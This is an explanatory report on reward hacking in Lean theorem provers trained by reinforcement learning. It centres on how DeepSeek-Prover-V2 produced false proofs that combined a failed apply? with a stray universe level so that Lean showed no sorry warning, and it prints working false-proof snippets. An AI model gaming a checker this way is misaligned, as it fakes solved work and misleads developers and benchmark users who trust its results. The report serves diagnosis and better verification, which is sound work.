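# Exploits reported in publicly released theorem provers trained by reinforcement learning

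## How these provers are trained and what Lean's checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks whether the proof is valid. Mathematicians use Lean to formalise existing mathematics, much of which they collect in a shared library called Mathlib. AI developers use it to train language models that write proofs, because Lean can check any number of attempts without a human grader. Several developers have released such models, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and LongCat-Flash-Prover. Outsiders or the developers themselves found that some of these models produced "proofs" that passed the automatic check but did not prove the theorem.

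Lean is designed to reject bad proofs, but it consists of several programs working together, and only one of them provides the mathematical guarantee.

### One theorem from source text to kernel

Take the claim that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

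Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean code rather than ordinary language. It introduces two propositions, gives the name h to the assumption that both hold, and ends with the claim. The word `by` starts a list of tactics, which are commands that carry out a proof step or search for one. Here `constructor` splits the goal into two goals, q and p, and each `exact` line proves one of them using the matching half of h.

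According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, the parser next turns the text into a syntax tree, and the elaborator translates the tree into Lean's core language, which is far smaller than the language people write. The elaborator also runs the tactics during this translation. The tactics produce a proof term, in this case roughly `fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left`. This function takes the assumption apart and puts it back together in the other order. In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a term has the right type.

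The kernel, a small C++ program, does that check. If the term passes, Lean adds `swap_and` to the environment, its record of definitions and theorems, and later proofs can cite it. According to *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, a teaching file from Brown University's CS1715, the environment "stores no trace of a tactic."

The front end consists of the parser, the elaborator, the tactics, and a log of errors, warnings and other messages that Lean shows the user. Nobody has to trust a tactic, however complicated, because it must produce a term that the kernel can check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, limits this argument to exported proofs, which are written out in the core language for a separate program to check. A user who skips the export also trusts the parser and the elaborator.

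A file can also change Lean's front end. A command can define new syntax, which takes effect from the next command on, and a tactic can run arbitrary code. Mathematicians like this flexibility because it lets them write Lean in something close to their own notation, but it is a liability for a program that has to check files written by a model in training.

### Sorry and the axiom check

A user who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual. The kernel accepts this because it takes axioms as given. The usual sign that a proof is incomplete is the message "declaration uses 'sorry'", which comes from the front end, the part of Lean that carries no guarantee.

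A sounder test is to list the axioms a theorem rests on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once a user has formed a quotient, a type in which they are supposed to count as the same.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to be non-empty, and the law of the excluded middle rests on it.

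The command `#print axioms swap_and` reports that the example depends on no axioms. If the proof were a `sorry`, the command would list `sorryAx`. It also checks the lemmas that a proof cites, so it lists `sorryAx` for a theorem that looks finished but relies on an unfinished lemma. Lean's editor still shows check marks beside such a theorem. An axiom check means running this command and allowing only the three standard axioms.

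The check has also had faults. Wieser (2025) asked on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, for a tool that forbids non-standard axioms. In that thread, Thomas Zhu warned that the function that produces the axiom list could return an empty list for a proof that should have shown `sorry`.

In the *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommend checking that group more strictly, by comparing the submitted theorem with a trusted copy and re-checking the exported proof where the submitter can't interfere. Even this procedure can't establish that the proved statement is the one people had in mind.

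### How a training program talks to Lean

A training program gets Lean's messages through a read-eval-print loop (REPL) rather than the editor a person would use. The REPL is a Lean process that stays open, takes in code and returns a result. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on Lean tooling, describes this exchange as using JSON, a plain data format. Keeping the process open saves time because loading Mathlib is slow. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports saving about ten seconds per check by loading the library once and reusing it, with a REPL scheduler taken from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

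*Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé et al., 2025) describes the larger version of this arrangement used to train Kimina-Prover. The server runs many REPLs in parallel. It splits each incoming script into a header of imports and a body, then sends only the body to a process that has already loaded the same imports. On 64 processor cores, the server processed 9,419 proofs in just under eight minutes, about half the time it needed when every proof started a new process.

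For each script, the reply contains Lean's warnings and errors, an identifier for the environment, the time taken and, on request, a trace of the tactics. Other code then turns the reply into a verdict. In the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the verdict is FAIL if there are errors, SORRY if something remains unproved, and PASS otherwise. This kind of PASS is weak because it depends on the absence of bad messages, which can mean either that the proof is fine or that the front end failed to report a problem. A developer who also wants a list of axioms has to request it.

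Some provers recheck the proofs they find. *Aristotle* (2025), a report on a prover from the company Harmonic, describes a checker that writes each proof into a self-contained file, runs the file through Lean again to look for kernel errors, and checks which axioms the proof uses.

### The verifier reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that are rewarded. These provers receive a reward, called a verifier reward, when the checker accepts their output. The checker is the whole program that decides whether an output counts as a proof.

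Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe a typical recipe in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*. In each round, they drew 256 problems and had the model write 32 candidate proofs for each. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. Early in training, they also penalised proofs that strayed from the model's own plan. They kept only problems that the model found hard but could sometimes solve, since it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

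Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each proof with the others written for the same problem. In its usual form it subtracts the group's average reward from the proof's own reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how hard the update pushes the model towards that output or away from it. If the checker accepts a share p of the group, the advantage works out as

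- √((1 − p)/p) for an accepted proof
- −√(p/(1 − p)) for a rejected one.

These formulas don't depend on why the checker accepted a proof, so a wrongly accepted proof gets the same reward as a correct one. The fewer attempts pass, the larger the advantage of each accepted proof. It is 1 when half of the 32 attempts pass and about 5.6 when only one does. If the only accepted proof of a hard problem is bogus, the update pushes the model towards it several times more strongly than it would towards a correct proof of an easier problem that half the attempts solve.

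Other developers use different algorithms but still depend on the checker. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) drops the normalisation. This shrinks the differences, but the lone accepted proof is still reinforced most strongly. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), by the Numina and Kimi teams, reports rounds of 1,000 problems with eight attempts each and a different loss function. The reward is again 1 or 0 from the Lean compiler.

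Developers also use the checker to select later training data. In expert iteration, which DeepSeek used before the reinforcement learning stage, they collect the proofs that the checker accepts and train the next version of the model to imitate them. Ren and colleagues trained their smaller model partly on outputs that the larger one produced during reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues built the first training set for Goedel-Prover-V2 by running DeepSeek's published models at large scale. If the checker accepts proofs that contain an exploit, models trained on those proofs could in principle learn it, even when they come from a different developer.

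### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is an output that the checker accepts even though it does not prove the intended formal statement by permitted means. The term does not imply intent, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, and a model can come to use an exploit regularly after finding it by accident. The reported cases fall into four kinds.

The simplest exploit is a false proof with a hole that Lean or the software around it fails to report. The best-known case involves `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a fitting lemma. In older versions of Lean, it could leave a hidden `sorry` without the usual warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of Lean benchmarks, counts at least three affected proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

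Other outputs use methods that the evaluation's rules ban. A model might add an axiom that asserts the conclusion, or it might call `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code, so the compiler has to be correct as well as the kernel. The theorem may well be true even so. Whether the output is an exploit depends on the rules, which differ. Lean's developers regard compiled computation inside well-vetted tactics as generally trustworthy, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues want evaluations to disallow `native_decide` or restrict it carefully. If a developer never stated a rule, it is hard to call the output a violation.

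A model can also change what it is proving. It might rewrite the theorem itself, which a comparison with the original text would catch. More subtly, it might change the context. In the `swap_and` example, a line placed above the theorem could redefine the symbol `∧` so that `q ∧ p` stands for something trivial. The theorem's text would stay the same and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not establish the original statement. According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the open-source evaluation code of the time allowed this. It checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem matched, but let the model edit everything around the theorem.

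A valid proof of a misformalised statement, one that does not say what the original problem says, is a borderline case. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a problem about differences can become false or trivial if the translator, whether a person or a model, chose the wrong kind of number. A translator can also write contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. A prover that exploits such an error has proved the formal statement it received by permitted means, so on a strict reading of the definition, the mistake is the translator's and the prover has done nothing wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore classify these cases as "fidelity issues", separate from "evaluation loopholes". They are included here because they affect scores in the same way, by giving the model credit for a problem it did not solve. A stricter check of the proof cannot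 help, because the proof is valid.

### The benchmarks and the released systems

Four benchmarks, or collections of formal statements for testing provers, come up repeatedly:

- miniF2F has 488 mostly competition problems at school level, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, in two halves of 244; published scores normally refer to the test half.
- PutnamBench draws on the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates; Ren and colleagues count 658 problems in it and Lin and colleagues 644.
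- CombiBench has 100 problems in combinatorics.
- ProverBench has 325 problems, which DeepSeek published along with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including 15 from recent rounds of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

Developers report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 82.4% on miniF2F at pass@32 and 88.9% at pass@8192. A large k makes sense if the checker is sound, since one correct proof settles a theorem. But if the checker has a flaw, a large k gives the model more chances to exploit it. If a model cannot solve a problem but finds an exploit once in a thousand attempts, the problem has about a 3% chance of counting as solved at pass@32 and is close to certain to count at pass@8192.

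How far outsiders can investigate depends on what the developer released. With the weights, they can rerun the model. With the proofs, they can re-check the outputs behind a score, and with the checker's code, they can see what the reward would have accepted. The Lean version also matters, because a new release can introduce or fix faults. The *Goedel-Prover-V2-8B* model card on Hugging Face lists version 4.9 for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B uses the same set-up, as several later provers did. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the `apply?` fault as fixed from version 4.20.0 onward, and all the versions in the table are older than that.

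| System | Date | Parameters | Lean version reported | Weights published | Proofs published | Checker published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 7B | 4.9 | yes | unclear | yes |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 7B and 671B | 4.9.0 | yes | yes, for miniF2F | same test environment as V1.5 |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 1.5B, 7B and 72B | 4.9 for miniF2F; 4.15.0 for the server's speed tests | 1.5B and 7B; larger models later | unclear | yes (Kimina Lean Server) |
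| Goedel-Prover-V2 | July–August 2025 | 8B and 32B | 4.9.0-rc1 | yes | unclear | yes |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | March 2026 | 560B, about 27B active at a time | 4.15 | yes | unclear | yes, the syntax-tree check |

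## The false apply? proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in late April 2025. Within days, users of the Lean forum found that three of its published proofs prove nothing. One, `algebra_amgm_prod1toneq1_sum1tongeqn`, was among the released solutions to miniF2F's validation problems. The other two, `putnam_2005_a4` and `putnam_2007_b4`, came from the smaller 7B model, and Ren and colleagues included them in an appendix as examples of its PutnamBench proofs.

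All three theorems are true, but each proof uses the library search tactic `apply?` in place of the real mathematics. This alone would not have passed DeepSeek's checker, because in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, an `apply?` that finds nothing normally triggers the same warning as a `sorry`. The warning disappeared because the proofs also contained an unrelated mistake, and Lean mishandled the combination.

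### A false theorem with no error message

The researcher Jason Rute posted a short example in the Zulip thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. Slightly shortened, it "proves" that any two natural numbers are equal:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem all_equal (n m : Nat) : n = m := by
  calc
    n = Cardinal.toNat n := by simp
    _ = Cardinal.toNat m := by apply?
    _ = m := by simp
```

The statement covers every pair of natural numbers, so it includes 0 = 1. The word `calc` starts a chain of equalities, each with its own proof, and `_` stands for the right-hand side of the line above.

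Cardinal numbers measure the size of collections, finite or infinite, and `Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal into a natural number. The first line of the chain converts n to a cardinal and back, which gives n, and the simplification tactic `simp` proves this correctly. The last line does the same for m. The middle line requires a proof that the two converted numbers are equal, which is the original false claim in another form. No lemma can prove it, so `apply?` prints partial suggestions and fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`.

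The argument doesn't need the cardinals, and using them introduces a mistake about universes. Lean sorts its types into levels, called universes, to avoid the paradoxes that a type of all types would cause. Mathlib has a separate copy of the cardinals for each level. The example doesn't specify which copy it uses, and any of them would work for natural numbers. Aaron Liu explained in the thread that Lean leaves the level blank while it works through the proof, then turns the blank into a parameter with a name such as `u_1`. The theorem is about natural numbers and has no universe parameter, so Lean rejects it with the error that `u_1` occurs neither in the theorem's type nor among the levels the user declared.

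A user who saw that error would know that the proof had failed. In Lean 4.9.0 it never appeared.

### How the messages went missing

In Lean, an ordinary `sorry` marks a gap that the user left deliberately, while a synthetic `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean inserts when something has gone wrong, so that it can continue with the rest of the code. Any part of Lean that inserts a synthetic `sorry` should log an error first. Lean relies on this rule to keep its output readable. It hides later errors whose text contains a synthetic `sorry`, on the assumption that they result from a mistake it has already reported.

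`apply?` broke the rule. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault through Lean's source code:

1. `apply?` finds no lemma that finishes the goal. It calls an internal function, `admitGoal`, which fills the gap with a synthetic `sorry`, but it logs no error.
2. Once the tactics have run, Lean checks the proof for universe levels that the statement doesn't mention. It finds one and raises an error.
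3. The content of that error includes the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hides it.
4. The hidden error still stops Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean never reaches the step that would send the proof to the kernel, add the theorem to the environment and issue the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'".

So Lean produces the universe error but hides it, and it never gets as far as producing the `sorry` warning.

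Zhu reduced the fault to a two-line "proof" of `False`, the proposition that has no proof: `have := Type*`, which introduces a stray universe level directly, and `apply?`. The VS Code editor showed no errors or warnings, and a command-line build that treats warnings as failures also succeeded. In the same thread, Kim Morrison tried to use the result in a further proof and got the error "unknown identifier 'f'", because Lean had not stored a theorem of that name. Morrison therefore called the fault a user interface bug and not a soundness bug, which would have let someone derive other false theorems from this one.

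This distinction protects mathematicians who build on earlier results, since the next file that cites the theorem will fail, but not a training program that checks each proof once and never cites it. Huajian Xin, who worked on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and did early work on V2, said on the forum that the V1.5 checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that V2 should use the same method. Such a checker accepts the false proof because Lean prints no message about the gap.

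### Replacing apply? with sorry

If `sorry` replaces `apply?` in the example, Lean reports the universe error. The proof has the same gap and the same stray level, but an ordinary `sorry` doesn't cause Lean to hide errors. A forum user, RexWang, reported this result for a similar false theorem about two natural numbers. Lean still stops before the step that issues the "declaration uses 'sorry'" warning, so the warning doesn't appear, but a checker that reads messages can now detect the error.

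Removing the stray level also exposes the gap. Pietro Monticone ran `example : False := by apply?` in Lean 4.9.0 and got the usual `sorry` warning. Only one of the four combinations is silent:

| How the proof fills the gap | Without a stray universe level | With a stray universe level |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | `sorry` warning; Lean stores the theorem | universe error; Lean does not store the theorem |
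| `apply?` that finds nothing | `sorry` warning; Lean stores the theorem | no error and no `sorry` warning; Lean does not store the theorem |

Some forum users had first suspected that the volume of output was crowding out other messages. On the miniF2F proof, `apply?` prints hundreds of lines of suggestions, and VS Code marks at most 500 messages in the text. Two tests count against this explanation. Auguste Poiroux found that the REPL passes on every message, and that its output included the `sorry` warning for Lean 4.18.0 but not for 4.9.0. Zhu then reproduced the fault without `apply?` or its suggestions, by writing the synthetic `sorry` into the proof by hand. When Zhu changed the flag from synthetic to ordinary, the error came back.

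### The three proofs

`putnam_2005_a4` is the cleanest case. The problem concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If the matrix contains an a × b block of 1s, the task is to show that ab ≤ n. The model's proof notes that a ≤ n and b ≤ n, then runs the same kind of chain as the example above:

- ab equals `Cardinal.toNat` of ab, which is correct
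- that is at most `Cardinal.toNat` of n, by `apply?`
- which equals n, also correct.

The proof does not justify its middle step. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows, and the two facts it does establish are too weak. When a = b = n = 2, both facts hold, but ab is 4. Zhu ran this proof in Lean 4.9.0 and got no warnings or errors.

`algebra_amgm_prod1toneq1_sum1tongeqn` states that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. This follows from the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. The model's proof starts by claiming that inequality for every sequence and every length m, and uses `apply?` in place of a proof of the claim. No library lemma could prove the claim as written, because it includes m = 0, where it is false. The sum of no numbers is 0 and Lean defines 0/0 as 0, so the arithmetic mean is 0, while the product of no numbers is 1, so the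 geometric mean is 1.

Here the stray level came from `Type*`, which the model had written into the proof, and the proof involved no cardinals. Lean 4.9.0 did print warnings for this file about tactics that it never executed, but these were style warnings of a kind that also appears with valid proofs, and none mentioned `sorry`.

DeepSeek used the validation half of miniF2F during training, so expert iteration may have added this false proof to the training data. DeepSeek has not published the data needed to check this.

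`putnam_2007_b4` is less certain. The problem asks for the number of pairs of real polynomials P and Q with P² + Q² = X²ⁿ + 1 and P of higher degree than Q. The answer is 2ⁿ⁺¹. The model's proof nests four restatements of this claim without any reasoning about polynomials. At the innermost level, it uses the lemma `Cardinal.natCast_inj` to turn the equation between natural numbers into one between cardinals, then calls `apply?`.

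The ingredients are the same, but nobody on the forum got the proof to compile as printed. Monticone found an error in the rewriting step just before `apply?`. Poiroux could not compile the proof in VS Code or through the REPL, and Zhu noticed faulty indentation, which DeepSeek may have introduced when typesetting the paper. Ammanamanchi and colleagues state that Lean 4.9.0 reports no errors for either Putnam proof. For this proof, their statement conflicts with the forum tests, unless they ran a repaired copy. The proof is certainly incomplete, and the same fault is the most likely reason that DeepSeek's checker accepted it, but the printed text is not enough to confirm this.

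### Why the 7B model wrote about cardinals

Ren and colleagues had noticed the 7B model's use of cardinals and presented it as a success in their April 2025 paper. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they reported that the 7B model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had not, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. They observed that the smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which did not appear in the larger model's output, and suggested that this helped with problems about finite sizes.

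The paper's results contain another sign of a problem. The 7B model has a mode in which it reasons in words before writing Lean code and a direct mode in which it writes only the code. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the direct mode solved 23 PutnamBench problems and the reasoning mode solved 11. Even the 671B model solved only 16 in direct mode. On the other four benchmarks in the paper, the 7B model did better with reasoning. Its direct mode also gained more from extra attempts on PutnamBench, since at 32 attempts it had solved 11 problems and the reasoning mode had solved 9. An exploit that the model produces only occasionally would give this pattern, but so would a real but unreliable skill.

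Zhu strongly suspected that every use of `Cardinal.toNat` by the 7B model was the same error. The two printed proofs are consistent with this, and DeepSeek later acknowledged that the model had used the fault on several PutnamBench problems. It is still unclear how many of the 13 were false, because a proof can legitimately use cardinals to solve a counting problem. `apply?` is a stronger warning sign. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, advised DeepSeek that any proof the model found with `apply?` was likely to be wrong, though he noted that the tactic can also finish a goal properly.

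Rute had earlier wondered why, if `apply?` could close any goal, the model did not use it everywhere. The table above suggests an answer. A failed `apply?` on its own produces a warning, and a stray universe level on its own produces an error, so neither alone would have earned a reward from the checker. Only the combination did, so the model had to produce both in the same proof before training could reinforce them. This is less likely to happen by chance than a single bad tactic, but training involved a very large number of attempts.

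It is also uncertain which training stage was responsible. The paper's heading attributes the pattern to reinforcement learning, but the pattern stood out in the direct mode, which DeepSeek developed mainly through expert iteration. The 7B model then went through reinforcement learning. Either method could have made the exploit more common once a few examples had been accepted.

### Which versions of Lean had the fault

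Forum users gave 4.12.0 as the last affected version, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the fault affected versions before 4.20.0 and cite pull request 8231, a change to Lean's code, as the fix. According to Zhu's thread, the accounts differ because Lean could fail to report this kind of problem in two ways, which its developers fixed at different times.

The exploit in DeepSeek's proofs worked up to Lean 4.12.0. Morrison found that error messages appeared as expected from 4.13.0, and Zhu traced the change to pull request 5402, which moved the check for stray universe levels later and let Lean recover from some errors. As a result, Lean goes on to add the theorem to the environment and issues the `sorry` warning as it does so. When Morrison ran the false theorem through a grading tool on Lean 4.15.0, the theorem was present and the warning appeared.

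That change left `apply?` as it was, still inserting a synthetic `sorry` without logging an error. Zhu soon found another way to trigger the silence in the versions current in May 2025:

```lean
partial def g :
  have : False := by apply?
  False := g
```

Lean accepted this even though `g` is not a function, and it failed to warn about the `sorry`. Zhu reported the problem, and two days later Morrison announced that pull request 8231 had fixed it, with the fix due in the third release candidate for 4.20.0.

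Version 4.12.0 is the right cut-off for DeepSeek's false proofs, because the later variant puts `apply?` in the type of a definition, and a prover that has to fill in the proof of a fixed theorem has no opportunity to do that. Version 4.20.0 is still useful as a conservative limit when choosing a version, since it covers both known variants.

The other provers tested with Lean 4.9 were therefore exposed too, but LongCat-Flash-Prover, which used 4.15, was not. Exposed models did not necessarily find the exploit; Xin said he had not seen `apply?` in any proof generated by V1.5.

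### A different fault in the axiom check

While investigating the miniF2F proof, Zhu found another fault, which forum users at first confused with this one. It affects `#print axioms` in Lean 4.19. A stray universe level triggers both faults, but the other one does not involve `apply?`.

Lean 4.19 correctly prints an error about the universe level for a theorem whose statement is `False` and whose proof is `have := Type*` followed by an ordinary `sorry`. But running `#print axioms` on the theorem then reports that it depends on no axioms, when the output should include `sorryAx`. Deming Xu tested a similar theorem and got the wrong output in a release candidate of 4.19.0 and the right one in 4.18.0.

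According to Zhu in the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread, newer versions of Lean process parts of a file in parallel and keep two records of what is stored. After the error, the theorem is in the general record but not in the kernel's. `#print axioms` finds the name in the general record, so it doesn't report the theorem as missing. It then looks for the proof in the kernel's record, finds nothing, and returns an empty list. Other tools that call the same internal function get the same empty list, as Zhu warned in Wieser's thread.

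In Lean 4.9.0, the false proof produces no error, but `#print axioms` fails because it can't find the theorem. In 4.19, Lean prints an error, but `#print axioms` then gives a clean result. A checker that relied on only one of these signals could therefore catch the false proof in one version and miss it in the other. DeepSeek's model could not have exploited the 4.19 fault, because the version it trained with did not have it. Zhu knew of no evidence that DeepSeek's checker ran `#print axioms`.

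## How the DeepSeek fault was found and answered

DeepSeek released its prover on 30 April 2025. The 671B model caught the Lean forum's attention by solving 49 PutnamBench problems. George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, called it a huge improvement in the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread and wrote to DeepSeek's service address for the proofs so he could validate them before listing the model. The mathematician Floris van Doorn joked about a proof that filled ten pages of the paper but found the results impressive. He wrote that earlier provers had mostly learned to give a couple of useful facts to an automatic solver.

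At that point, outsiders had the weights, the miniF2F solutions, and the two PutnamBench proofs by the 7B model that DeepSeek had printed in Appendix B of the paper.

### Two proofs in an appendix

On 1 May a forum user, Wang Jingting, pointed out that both proofs in Appendix B used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Wang had tried the 7B model locally and thought it worked very well, so the post was more a puzzled question than an accusation. Jason Rute agreed that the first proof looked wrong, because it ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. He suggested that either PutnamBench had misstated the problem and made it easy, or DeepSeek's checker was faulty, in which case the published scores might be much too high.

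In the first test, which took less than three hours, Mantas Baksys, one of Kimina-Prover's developers, reported that the Kimina Lean Server flagged such proofs as incomplete. Marco Dos Santos then posted the server's output for the first proof, which showed no errors but counted the proof as valid only if `sorry` was allowed. This ruled out the explanation more favorable to DeepSeek, that the statement was easy and the proof correct, because a correct proof would have no gap.

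The Kimina server and DeepSeek's checker probably gave different results because they ran different versions of Lean, not because of the server's design. The server's developers had run their speed tests on Lean 4.15.0, which prints the warning that DeepSeek's checker never received. A Kimina server running 4.9.0 would have received the same messages as DeepSeek's checker and would probably have passed the proof too. Auguste Poiroux remarked later that day that the discussion would never have happened if DeepSeek had used 4.15.0.

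Poiroux also checked all the published miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.9.0 using LeanInteract, his own interface to Lean. He found no problems and concluded that DeepSeek had probably made a mistake in the appendix. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed out an `apply?` in one of those proofs, for the validation problem about arithmetic and geometric means.

A copying error could explain a bad proof in an appendix, but not one in a file of supposedly verified code. And because an independent tool had now also accepted the proof, the fault could not be limited to DeepSeek's software.

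### Explanations that failed

Poiroux first suspected the REPL, which had recently had faults that let through wrong `apply?` proofs. But those faults occurred only in a mode that runs one tactic at a time, and DeepSeek appeared to submit whole files. By the evening he had seen that the warning was also missing in the editor, which does not use the REPL.

Monticone then showed that a bare `apply?` did produce the warning, so something else about these proofs had to explain its absence. For about an hour the leading explanation was Thomas Zhu's, that the tactic's suggestions were crowding out other messages. Poiroux went further and wondered whether the model had learned to flood the log to hide errors elsewhere in its code, but his check of the REPL's output ruled that out.

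The thread already contained two clues to the real cause. Monticone had noticed that `putnam_2005_a4` failed to compile if `sorry` replaced `apply?`, which is odd because both leave the same gap. He was probably seeing the universe error that `apply?` had been hiding, but nobody recognized it yet. Just after Zhu called the overlap between `apply?` and the universe problem a complete coincidence, Rute asked whether `Cardinal.toNat` might have the same effect as the `Type*` in the miniF2F proof and posted his example that "proves" any two natural numbers equal.

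Early on 2 May, Zhu set up a clean project with Lean 4.9.0 and the matching Mathlib and compiled DeepSeek's files without a REPL. The warning was still missing, so the fault was in Lean itself. About eighteen hours after Wang's question, Zhu opened a separate thread reproducing the fault. An hour later he wrote that he needed to take back much of what he had said the day before.

### A bug in Lean or a bug in the pipeline

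On the evening of 1 May, before anyone knew the cause, Rute wrote in bold that the miniF2F proof was likely a case of "an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean". He had at first called it a soundness bug. Patrick Massot, a mathematician and long-time Lean contributor, asked him to remove the sentence and stick to facts. Massot said that a soundness bug is a fault in the kernel, and that the kernel had not malfunctioned. He thought the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which "simply doesn't check the Lean kernel accepts the proof".

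Rute replied that re-checking exported proofs with a separate program would catch the problem, but he guessed that 99% of Lean users never do that, and said a student could use the same trick to cheat on a homework assignment. Luigi Massacci doubted that users were so unaware and thought it most reasonable to call the pipeline's lack of external checking the bug. Rute settled on "bug in Lean" and apologised for being too sensationalist.

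The disagreement arose partly because Rute mistakenly thought the model had also defeated `#print axioms`, so that even a diligent developer would have seen nothing suspicious. The clean axiom list that alarmed him came from the separate fault in Lean 4.19. In DeepSeek's version of Lean, running the command after each proof would have caught all the false proofs of this kind.

On that point Massot was right about the pipeline, but Zhu's result the next day supported Rute's choice of words. Lean's build command had reported success on a file whose theorem Lean had silently dropped, which is a bug by any ordinary standard. On 1 May Zhu had blamed the pipeline, but he now thought that the model had "actually discovered and exploited this bug/feature of Lean". The two descriptions are compatible, since Lean failed to report an error and DeepSeek's checker treated the absence of an error as proof.

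People in the thread also argued about whether `apply?` should leave a `sorry` at all. Zhu wanted the tactic to leave the goal open when it finds nothing, which he thought would help people as well as language models. Massot did not want to make Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents. Eric Wieser explained that without the placeholder, users would see an "unsolved goals" error on a goal they were still working on. DeepSeek's model had exploited a convenience for people working in an editor, who can see that the search has failed.

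### Whether training taught the trick

The most useful early evidence is Huajian Xin's remark that `apply?` appeared in V2's proofs but not in V1.5's. V1.5 had the same loophole, so something in the development of V2 must have led the model to exploit it. The 7B model's frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat` also suggests this, because the cardinals in `putnam_2005_a4` serve no purpose except to trigger the fault.

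Forum users found it plausible that training had caused this. Zhu noted that the model needs to write `apply?` only once to find the exploit. GasStationManager, who wrote the proof-checking tool SafeVerify, argued in the replies to Rute's to-do list for DeepSeek that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit it comes across, because the output is rewarded as a correct proof. These arguments are about what such training tends to do. DeepSeek has published no training logs, so outsiders cannot see when the checker first accepted a proof of this kind or whether such proofs became more common afterwards.

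Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, came closer to measuring the fault. They ran the released 7B model on 659 PutnamBench problems and listed the axioms used by every proof that compiled. They did this for proofs sampled directly and for proofs found by a tree search, which breaks a problem into subgoals and makes more attempts where earlier ones succeeded.

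| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Dependent on `sorryAx` | Left after the axiom check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Direct sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With direct sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts added five apparent solutions, but only one passed the check. The tree search found more real proofs and more false ones, though Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false ones to the search.

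They ran the same check on Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover, across four benchmarks, and found no accepted proof that depended on `sorryAx`. The fault therefore seems specific to the DeepSeek model rather than common to language-model provers. The Goedel-Prover-V2-8B result is the more interesting one because its developers had built their first training set from the output of DeepSeek's models. If that data contained any false proofs, the check found no sign of their effect on the finished prover.

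Vamshi and Yang ran their experiment in Lean 4.15.0, which no longer hides the warning. Their false proofs got through because the first test checked only whether the file compiled and whether its source contained `sorry`, and a failed `apply?` passes that test with or without a stray universe level. The counts therefore show how often the model falls back on `apply?`, not the number of problems on which it would have got a false proof past DeepSeek's checker. Still, many of the suspicious proofs combined `apply?` with the cardinal lemmas, which serve no purpose in Lean 4.15.0. One would expect this if training had taught the model to use the two together.

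Vamshi and Yang's runs appear to have used the model's reasoning mode, although the exploit had seemed more typical of the mode that writes only code. Their token counts work out to about 10,000 tokens per directly sampled proof. Ren and colleagues reported an average on miniF2F of 4,489 tokens for the reasoning mode and 443 for the code-only mode.

Rute, however, asked why a model with such a trick did not use it everywhere. Part of the answer is that the trick needs two ingredients. Leni Aniva, who develops another interface to Lean, suggested that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for it to settle on one kind of output.

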